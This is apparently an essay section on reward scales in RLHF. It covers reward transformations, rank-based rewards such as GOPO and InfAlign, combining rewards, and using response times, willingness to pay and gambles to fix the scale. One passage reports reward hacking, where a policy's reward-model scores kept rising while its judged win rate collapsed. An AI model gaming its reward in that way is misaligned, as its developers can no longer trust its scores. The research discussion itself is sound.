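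The reward scale also affects how fast a policy approaches the formula's solution, which matters because developers may stop training long before the policy reaches it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model orders all responses correctly. This happens when the responses that the policy is likely to give have almost the same reward. As the variance of those rewards falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Developers often normalise rewards, which corrects a scale that is too small overall but not one that is flat where most responses lie.

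In some experiments, training on a learned reward improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. A scale can therefore be good for training without measuring what people value.

### Which trained policies order alone can rank

On every prompt, a policy trained to the formula's solution first-order stochastically dominates the reference policy in the reward model's order. The weight exp(r/β) rises with the reward, so responses above any given reward have an average weight at least as large as the average over all responses. Their share of the trained policy's output is therefore at least as large as their share of the reference policy's. This remains true if we transform the rewards by any increasing function, even a different one for each prompt.

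The proof is shorter for best-of-n. If a single response has probability F(u) of being at or below level u, the best of n independent responses has probability F(u)ⁿ, which is never larger. Similarly, a policy with a larger n dominates one with a smaller n, and a policy with a smaller β dominates one with a larger β on the same scale. A developer can tell whether such a policy is better than the model it came from without knowing the distances between rewards.

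Both policies in the table dominate the reference policy, but neither dominates the other, because the policy trained on log₂ r is better on prompt 1 and the other is better on prompt 2. Both scales satisfy Sun and colleagues' condition, since all four responses keep their order, including across prompts. Two order-consistent reward models can thus produce different policies, and their shared order doesn't show which policy is better.

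Dominance in the learned order also does not protect against mistakes in that order. If a reward model ranks confident wrong answers above cautious right ones, increasing n makes wrong answers more common, even though best-of-n still dominates by the reward model's scores.

### Choosing a transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether some increasing transformation of the reward is better for training than the others. They started from the goal that the trained policy should give each response with probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times p^(1/β), where p is the probability that people would call the response good. Matching this to the exponential formula shows that the reward must be log p.

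They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen comparison response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the transformed reward:

u = log(1 / (1 + e^−(r − c)))

where c is the reward of the comparison response. Well below c, this is close to a straight line, and above c it soon flattens out. Suppose one response beats the comparison response 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. With β = 1, training on the original rewards multiplies the second response's odds against the first by 10, while training on the transformed ones multiplies them by only 1.01. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the responses are still poor, as the logarithm did in the two-prompt example.

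Pairwise choices leave an unknown constant in each prompt's rewards. The effect of a curved transformation depends on that constant, and subtracting c removes it. Subtracting 4 from both of prompt 2's rewards in the example gives 2 and 8, which fit the same choices. But the gap between their logarithms rises from 1 to 2, so both prompts now improve equally.

The result then depends on the comparison response. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the reference policy and used them to estimate the 85th percentile of its rewards. A helpfulness response therefore counts as good if it scores higher than most of what the reference policy already produces. If nine in ten of that policy's responses to a medical question are dangerous, the response at the 85th percentile may be dangerous too.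 Replacing it with the best possible answer adds at most 0.69 to the transformed reward, however much harm that prevents.

In their experiments, the transformation gave better results than the original rewards for the same amount of drift. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later compared the transformation with other ways of reshaping rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and had another AI model judge its responses against those it gave before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are corrected for length.

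| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.1% |
| Minus the running mean, divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' transformation | 47.6% |
| 1 / (1 + e^−(r − c)), Fu and colleagues' method | 70.8% |

These differences are large for changes that leave the order of rewards almost untouched. Curvature is probably not the main cause, because rescaling between the minimum and maximum comes within four points of the best method, even though it only shifts and shrinks the rewards at any one time. Shrinking the rewards amounts to a stronger penalty for drift, and Fu and colleagues also found that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. With the original reward, the policy's scores kept rising while its win rate collapsed, so the successful methods helped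 mostly by keeping the policy away from the reward model's mistakes.

### Replacing rewards with ranks

Another response is to discard the distances between rewards. *InfAlign*, as described earlier, replaces a reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) does the same. The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the constant that makes the probabilities in the exponential formula sum to 1 is always β(e^(1/β) − 1). Knowing this constant in advance allows training on single scored responses instead of pairs.

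Using ranks as the reward also makes the trained policy drift by the same amount on every prompt. Moving from a median response to a top one counts equally whether the prompt asks for a spelling correction or medical advice, so using ranks means choosing a scale to replace the unknown one.

Developers still have to choose how to space the ranks. *InfAlign* finds that even spacing suits a model that gives one response, while a convex function such as exp(10u), where u is the rank, works better if users will see the best of four responses. Against an attacker who tries a harmful request four times and keeps the worst answer, −exp(−10u) works well because it spaces the lowest ranks further apart.

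*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks within the small group of responses sampled for each prompt during training. The usual method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of adding a constant to a prompt's rewards or changing their unit, but it doesn't remove nonlinearity in the scale. GOPO instead gives the best response 2, the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. If seven of eight responses are nearly identical and the lowest-ranked one is dangerous, the dangerous one is placed only as far below the seventh as the seventh is below the sixth.

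In tests on summaries and conversation, GOPO reached a given quality in fewer training steps than GRPO, and AI judges usually preferred its responses. Larger updates may explain part of this. With eight responses per prompt, Choi and colleagues' formula gives the random part of GOPO's updates an average squared size about 1.7 times that of GRPO's. The policies trained with GOPO also drifted faster.

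### Combining several rewards

When several rewards are added together, the scale matters even for best-of-n, because a nonlinear change to one reward can change which response has the highest total. Wang and colleagues give an example of the problem with untransformed Bradley–Terry rewards. One response beats its comparison response 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Another wins 45 per cent of the time on one measure and 99 per cent on the other. Both responses get the same total reward, because each one's odds multiply to 81.

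After the transformation, adding rewards means multiplying the probabilities of being good, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the other. With β = 1, training then raises the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 1.8. If judgements of different qualities are independent given the prompt and the response, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect. Adding transformed rewards is better than adding the original ones when a response must not fail in any respect. When qualities can make up for each other, as brevity and detail can, a developer may want the trade-off that the transformation suppresses.

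NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team added ratings with fixed weights. A later NVIDIA paper, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), points out that GRPO loses information if developers add the rewards before normalising them. Suppose two responses can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. GRPO gives the pair the same values, −0.71 and 0.71, whether the better response leads by one point or two. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so a two-point lead gives −1.41 and 1.41.

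Normalising each reward separately works well for the rewards that Liu and colleagues tested, such as correct answers, correct format and limited length. It is riskier for ratings, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of a difference. If one of two responses is rated 0.1 higher for helpfulness and 4 lower for correctness, the normalised differences cancel exactly when both ratings have equal weight.

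Liu and colleagues also found that weights often fail to set priorities when one reward is much easier to obtain, because the policy improves on the easy one regardless. To fix this, they give the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a set level. The designer must choose that level but doesn't have to decide how much of one reward is worth a given amount of the other.

### Tasks with many steps

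*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) notes that when the total reward is a sum over many steps, as in robot control, applying an increasing function to the total preserves the order of whole runs, but applying it to each step's reward may not. Suppose one run earns 3 and 3, and another earns 1 and 4. The first has the higher total, 6 to 5. If we replace each step's reward r with 2ʳ, the second leads 18 to 16. Even picking the best of several finished runs then gives a different result, so a change of scale has to preserve the order of whole runs, not just of single steps.

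Yu's method trains a policy using only comparisons of how runs continue from a given step. He proves that when outcomes are deterministic and the policy's later choices are fixed, the method's updates favour actions in the order of their true values. In experiments on six tasks, comparisons did not perform detectably worse than numerical totals used in the same way, but they did not match a standard method with numerical rewards on a simulated running robot.

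This changes when rewards depend on chance. Suppose one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90 per cent of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it, although its mean reward is −1.1. Training with GRPO also led to the second action in all 20 of Yu's runs, even though GRPO uses the actual reward values. GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses, which limits how much one terrible outcome can count. In a group of eight, that outcome can be at most about two and a half standard deviations below the mean, whether the loss is 20 or 20,000.

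### What a scaling law for order-only data assumes

A result from September 2026 seems to show that order is enough for training after all. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much a policy can improve given a drift budget K and M pairwise comparisons. They prove that:

gain in mean reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the share of responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. The limit is the same whether the better response always wins or the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In both cases, some policy comes within a constant factor of nearly the same limit. Noiseless comparisons show only the order of the responses, so knowing how far apart their rewards are appears to add little.

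But the theorem assumes that every response's true reward is drawn independently from one known normal distribution, which supplies the missing scale. Among three responses, the best is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the middle one at the mean and the worst 0.85 below it. Aouad and colleagues turn ranks into rewards in this way. The assumption also gives every prompt the same distribution of rewards, so it rules out the conflict in the two-prompt example, where the scale determined which prompt had more to gain.

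Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for people and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. With noiseless choices, the gains from both best-of-n and exponential weighting rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log M. This is good evidence that order-only data can produce large improvements over a reference policy. However, the experiments measured all gains on the large model's scale, so they don't test whether two policies that improve different prompts would rank in the same order on a different scale.

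## What extra information can fix the scale

In the earlier example of three responses, policy A always gives the middle one, and policy B gives the worst or the best with equal probability. A has the higher mean exactly when the step from worst to middle is larger than the step from middle to best. We can't tell from ratings which step is larger, and we can tell from pairwise choices only if all comparisons are equally noisy. Several other kinds of data might let us tell, but each requires its own assumption.

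| Extra information | Assumption it replaces | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | The shape of the distribution of quality | Equal quality takes equally long to judge for both policies |
| Willingness to pay | The link function | Money has constant value, and people mean the sums they state |
| Judgments of whole systems | Averaging over responses | A small sample shows people enough |
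| Choices between gambles | Equal steps between ratings | People maximise expected utility |
| Shared reference cases | Shared thresholds | Everyone sees the cases the same way |
| Outside outcomes | Equal steps between ratings | The chosen outcome is the one that matters |

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when a case is clear. In 1931, W. N. Kellogg found that people identify the brighter of two lights sooner when the difference in brightness is larger. Psychologists call this the chronometric effect. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) use it to study differences among people who chose the same survey category, where Bond and Lang had found the problem.

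Their argument is simplest with two categories, and so with one threshold τ. Suppose a rater says whether a response is good enough, and takes less time the further its quality lies from τ. Let d(t) be the distance at which the decision takes exactly t seconds. Then:

share of "yes" answers within t seconds = share of responses with quality of at least τ + d(t)

We don't know d(t), but if it is the same for two policies, comparing their shares of "yes" answers by time t compares their distributions at the same level of quality above the threshold. Comparing their shares of "no" answers does the same below the threshold. One policy therefore dominates another if, by every time t, its "yes" share is at least as large and its "no" share is no larger. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

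Suppose raters judge an old and a new policy as follows:

| Answers so far | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" within 2 seconds | 20% | 30% |
| "Yes" within 4 seconds | 40% | 50% |
| "Yes" in total | 60% | 70% |
| "No" within 2 seconds | 5% | 10% |
| "No" within 4 seconds | 20% | 18% |
| "No" in total | 40% | 30% |

The totals favour the new policy, but it has twice as many quick rejections, so it also produces more very bad responses and neither policy dominates. Liu and Netzer have a weaker condition for ranking means, which requires the new policy's lead in "yes" answers to be at least as large as its excess of "no" answers at every response time. Here the lead is 10 points and the excess is at most 5, so the new policy meets the condition if the pattern holds at all other times too.

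However, the weaker condition already restricts the scale, because it assumes that a two-second "no" lies as far below the threshold as a two-second "yes" lies above it. If we stretch the scale below the threshold, the quick rejections lie further from it, and the old policy can have the higher mean.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024, revised June 2026) turns this into a general theorem. If we knew exactly how response time depends on distance, we could recover the whole distribution. If we know only that response time falls with distance, we can detect only properties that survive every increasing change of scale, such as dominance. Response times can therefore show that a ranking holds on every scale, but when distributions cross, they can't determine the scale without further knowledge of how people decide.

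### What the survey of response times found

In April and May 2022, Liu and Netzer surveyed 8,007 Americans about happiness, satisfaction with work and social life, trust, politics, patience and risk-taking. Half could choose from two answers to each question and half from three. Liu and Netzer then asked them to refine their answer, for instance from "rather happy" to "very happy" or "moderately happy". To allow for slow readers, the researchers divided each response time by the time the same person took to state their marital status.

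People who gave the more extreme answer in the follow-up had answered the first question faster on average. This held in all 28 comparisons. The difference was significant at the 1 per cent level in 25 of them after adjusting for reading speed, but in only 7 without that adjustment.

Liu and Netzer then compared groups such as married and unmarried people on the two-answer questions. An ordered probit with equal spreads implies that one group dominates the other, and they used response times to test this. For risk-taking and for satisfaction with work and social life, the data never contradicted a ranking of the means and rarely contradicted dominance. For patience, they often contradicted both. Happiness, trust and politics fell in between. People with middle incomes appeared happier than those with low incomes by both tests, but neither test supported a further rise from middle to high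 incomes. The published abstract of *Happy Times* describes the evidence as consistent overall with "the qualitative validity of the conventional models".

That summary is fair, but passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The tests assume the ranking holds unless the data clearly contradict it, so it can easily pass when a group is small. For each question, one of the nine comparisons involved only the roughly 20 people without a high-school education.

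The questions with three answers produced no rankings. Someone in the middle category can be slow because they are close to either the upper or the lower threshold, so their response time doesn't show which threshold they are near. On a five-point scale, response times would therefore help only with the 1s and 5s. Follow-up questions could split the middle categories, but the chronometric effect did not appear in the follow-up times, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. A developer who wants to use response times would do better to ask raters yes-or-no questions.

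Benkert and colleagues used the same survey to ask whether extra income adds less happiness the richer people are. This question has the same structure as the choice between policies A and B, because it compares the middle-income group with a mixture of the low- and high-income groups. They found the data consistent with a higher mean for the middle group and clearly rejected a lower one.

They also checked their method against a known answer. In an experiment on COVID-19 vaccination, 34.2 per cent of people declined when the default was no appointment, and 30.3 per cent declined when the default was to keep one. The method used response times under these two defaults to predict that 33.8 per cent would decline with no default. The actual figure was 33.5 per cent, and the average of the two groups was 32.3 per cent. This is encouraging, but any prediction between the two groups' rates would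 have been within about three points of the actual figure. When the researchers resampled the data, their method was the most accurate of three in only 55 per cent of samples.

### Response times in reward models

Raters have to read AI outputs before judging them. If one policy writes longer answers, raters take longer over them regardless of quality, so the two policies no longer share the same d(t). Dividing by the rater's usual speed doesn't correct this, because the difference comes from the responses. Liu and Netzer say this kind of systematic difference limits their method.

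*ResponseRank*, from December 2025, makes a weaker assumption. It needs response times to be comparable only within a group of similar pairwise choices, such as those by one annotator. It sorts the choices in each group by response time and trains the reward model to put its reward gaps in the same order, with the fastest choice getting the largest gap. Knowing the order of the gaps would settle the ranking of policies A and B. The paper cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of all gaps fixes a scale except for its zero and unit.

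With simulated response times, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The simulation was built so that larger gaps produced faster choices, so it could not test whether people behave that way. On MultiPref, a dataset of real choices by 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help. The researchers suggest that the times were too noisy because annotators also had to enter reasons and other ratings.

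Two other signals in the same data did better. Ranking the gaps by how many of four annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But agreement between annotators is a choice frequency based on four choices, so it has the same weakness as the Bradley–Terry model. It can be high even when the difference in quality is small, as with an obvious spelling mistake.

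Response times have the same weakness. A rater can spot the spelling mistake in a second, but may need minutes to find a wrong dose in a long medical answer. If a developer treated faster judgments as larger reward gaps, the spelling correction would get the larger gap. Response times measure how easy a judgment is, so a developer can use them to measure importance only for comparisons that are equally easy to check.

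### Willingness to pay

Asking people what an improvement is worth to them addresses importance directly. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers make over 25,000 such judgments on pairs of AI responses. They chose the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For part of the dataset, they valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. By their own informal account, this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing.

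The reward model is then trained to make each reward gap equal to the stated dollar amount. This requires no link function, and a correction worth 50 dollars counts a hundred times as much as one worth 50 cents, even if people always choose the corrected response over the original in both cases.

On new examples, a model trained on the sums predicted the sums with 55.92 per cent less squared error than a model trained only on which response was better. The sums therefore contain a predictable pattern that isn't in the order. The lower error doesn't show that the sums measure value, since a model trained to predict sums should predict them better than one trained without them.

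The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic error around each pair's reward gap, but it doesn't specify how gaps are distributed across pairs. The distribution of the sums can therefore have thinner tails than a logistic one without contradicting the model, contrary to another argument by Whitfill and Slocum.

Their three training experiments compare DPO with a version that uses the sums:

- In the first, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on sums favoured the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 per cent.
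- In the second, an existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards. Training on the exact gaps led to a 50 per cent higher mean reward than training on the order.
- In the third, a small language model trained on the labelers' real judgments. Both methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent), but when larger sums counted for more, the version with sums led by 56.7 to 52.8 per cent. It did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style.

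The first experiment is the best evidence, because it checks sums against a direct judgment of two models. It may somewhat overstate how well the method works, since Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results. The third experiment is much weaker evidence because its results depended heavily on the penalty for drift. With a smaller penalty, the method with sums favoured the preferred response 65 per cent of the time and DPO 50 per cent, while with a larger one both did so only 34 per cent of the time.

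### Is money a good unit?

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* assumes that each dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how many they have already spent. This is reasonable for small sums but not for large ones. Suppose a labeler has 100 dollars and values money logarithmically. They would then pay up to 100 · (1 − e⁻ᵍ) dollars for an improvement with utility g.

| | True gain | Stated sums |
|---|---|---|
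| Policy A: one improvement | 2 | $86 |
| Policy B: three improvements of 0.5 each | 1.5 | $118 |

A is better, but B has the larger total because the labeler can't offer four times as much for an improvement that is four times as valuable. If all the gains were a hundredth as large, the labeler would offer $1.98 and $0.50 per improvement, almost exactly four to one. The method is thus least reliable for improvements that prevent serious harm, which is also where it could add the most.

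Labelers also differ in wealth, so Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's sums of money by the standard deviation of those sums. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by one constant changes nothing. But the adjustment divides by a different number for each labeler, and each labeler judged different pairs in the training data, so it changes the relative weight of prompts, which can reverse a ranking. The adjustment is harmless only if all labelers saw a similar mix of prompts and cared about them to a similar degree.

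Labelers didn't have to pay the sums they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier experiments in which real and hypothetical payments were broadly similar. Exaggerating every sum by the same factor would not change any ranking, but exaggerating only some, such as those for improvements that sound responsible, could. Labelers also don't need the answers themselves, and someone with a real medical question might value a correct dose far more than they do.

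People may not have a settled preference to report. On a small set of pairs that several of the five labelers judged, they agreed only about 67 per cent of the time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of them. The researchers found "slightly better" answers too inconsistent to use and tested their models only on pairs where one response was "much better". In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often construct such answers on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

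Neither study asked people to price a chatbot's answers in money, but doing so is surely no easier than choosing between two answers. Large stated sums are therefore useful for finding the improvements that matter, but the exact ratio between two sums deserves little trust.

### Judgments of whole systems

A developer can also ask people directly which policy they prefer. In the 2022 protocol by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, each person reads a few outputs from two systems and states the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. The average of these estimates determines the ranking. Each person weighs the good and bad outputs themselves, so nobody has to score individual responses or assume that the mean score is the right summary. The protocol assumes that people's estimates are right on average and that the chances for the two systems add up to 100 per cent.

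In the GPT-3 story experiment described earlier, where this protocol produced all five expected results, each person saw five stories per system.

| Comparison | Average stated chance that the first is better |
|---|---|
| Second-smallest model against smallest | 69% |
| Second-largest against second-smallest | 63% |
| Largest against second-largest | 58% |
| Human writers against smallest | 58% |
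| Human writers against largest | 54% |

The protocol "recovered" the fifth expected result, a tie between the human writers and the largest model, by finding no significant difference. The human writers' lead over the smallest model was oddly small, and significant only at the 10 per cent level. People rated the human writers at least level with the largest model, and each model ahead of the next smaller one, so the human writers should have beaten the smallest model by more than the gap between any two models adjacent in size. If the log odds added up as in the Bradley–Terry model, their chance of beating it would be about 86 per cent. The percentages may favour the right side, but they don't form a consistent scale.

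Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that their protocol doesn't measure how much better a system is. In a second experiment, with AI-generated images, people generally became more certain as they saw more examples, so the percentage partly reflects how many examples they had seen. People were overconfident when they saw only one example per system, and the researchers recommend showing at least four.

Five examples are also far too few to reveal rare failures. If one response in 200 is dangerous, only about 2.5 per cent of people shown five responses would see a dangerous one. The problem is harder with current systems because they fail less often, and their ordinary outputs differ less from one another than those of GPT-3's smallest and largest versions.

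The first training experiment in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* later used judgments of whole systems, which worked because the two models differed on only three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum note that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two full-scale models. Judging whole systems is therefore most useful for checking a ranking that a developer has reached some other way.

### Choices between gambles

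A policy that answers at random is a gamble over responses. The theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, described earlier, shows how choices between gambles can fix the scale. We set the worst response to 0 and the best to 1, which fixes only the zero and the unit. We then look for the probability p at which a person is indifferent between two options:

- getting the middle response for certain;
- getting the best response with probability p, and the worst one otherwise.

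If a person who maximises expected utility is indifferent between the middle response and a gamble that gives the best response with probability p and the worst otherwise, the middle response is worth p on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. With the example's original rewards of 1, 3 and 4, p is 2/3. On the scale 2ʳ, the rewards are 2, 8 and 16, and p is 3/7, or about 0.43. Both scales fit the same ratings, but they predict different choices when the gamble offers a one-half chance of the best response. A person whose utilities follow the original scale takes the middle response and prefers policy A, while a person whose utilities follow 2ʳ takes the gamble and prefers policy B.

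Once a few choices between a certain answer and a gamble have fixed the scale, it can also be used to rank policies that nobody compared. Suppose a medical question has four possible answers: dangerous, useless, partly correct and complete. A person would swap a useless answer for a gamble between a complete and a dangerous one only if the chance of the complete one were above 90 per cent. For a partly correct answer, the chance would have to be above 97 per cent. The four answers are then worth 0, 0.90, 0.97 and 1. A policy that gives useless and partly correct answers equally often averages 0.935, while one that gives complete answers 92 per cent of the time and dangerous ones otherwise averages 0.92. If the answers were scored 1 to 4 instead, the second policy would rank higher, averaging 3.76 against 2.5.

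If people only compare gambles over answers to the same prompt, each prompt keeps its own unit. To connect two prompts, we can ask a person what chance of improving the answer to prompt 1 is as good as improving the answer to prompt 2 for certain. If they say 20 per cent, the improvement on prompt 2 is a fifth as large as the one on prompt 1. This ratio is enough to rank policies across both prompts.

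However, people often don't maximise expected utility. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting 4,000 has a utility of 1, the first choice implies that 3,000 has a utility above 0.8, and the second implies that it is below 0.8. People seem to give extra weight to certainty.

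Benkert and colleagues cite research from 2024 that used response times to show that such contradictions reflect real preferences, not careless answers. The method above always offers the middle response as the certain option, so it probably overstates that response's value. A developer can reduce the problem by offering only options that involve some risk, and by checking whether different gambles imply the same scale.

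Small probabilities are also a problem. Suppose a person would give up a useless answer for a gamble between a complete answer and a dangerous one only when p, the chance of the complete answer, is above 0.99. The step from dangerous to useless is then 99 times as large as the step from useless to complete. If the true threshold is 0.999, it is 999 times as large, and few people can tell these probabilities apart by feel. Whitfill and Slocum leave choices between lotteries to future work, so how well labelers would handle them remains an open question.

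### Reference cases and outside outcomes

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, the shared descriptions mentioned earlier, in 2004. With AI outputs, a fixed reference response serves the same purpose. Suppose a strict rater gives the reference a 2 and a lenient rater gives it a 3. If both then give a new response a 3, the strict rater has rated it above the reference, while the lenient rater has rated it equal to the reference.

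Comparing a response with the reference shows only whether it is better or worse, not by how much. Bond and Lang describe even a common scale as "just one of an infinite number of equivalent scales".

Tying the ratings to a measured outcome does supply distances. We find the average outcome for responses with each rating and use those averages as the labels. The result then depends on the outcome. In the five-point example, policy Q had more responses than policy P at both the top and the bottom. Suppose a developer measures the following:

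| Rating | Minutes saved for the user | Responses without a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 | 80% |
| 3 | 10 | 95% |
| 4 | 15 | 98% |
| 5 | 20 | 99% |
| Average for P | 13.2 | 94.7% |
| Average for Q | 13.9 | 92.0% |

Q saves more time, and P makes fewer serious errors. Both columns rise with the rating, so both are valid ways to number the categories, but they rank the policies in opposite orders. Bond and Lang expect the same for happiness, where tying the scale to suicide risk may lead to different conclusions from tying it to something else. They compare happiness scales to school test scores, which also have no natural unit and which researchers have tied to later outcomes such as years of education.

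They also ask why anyone who cares about an outcome wouldn't measure it directly. For example, the American housing experiment Moving to Opportunity provides strong evidence that moving out of a poor neighbourhood reduced symptoms of depression, and this evidence doesn't depend on the happiness scale.

Cost is one reason to rate AI outputs rather than check every response for serious errors. Checking takes experts and ratings are cheaper, so a developer might check a sample and use ratings for the rest. This assumes that responses with the same rating have the same expected outcome whichever policy wrote them, which is false if Q's responses rated 1 contain more dangerous advice than P's.
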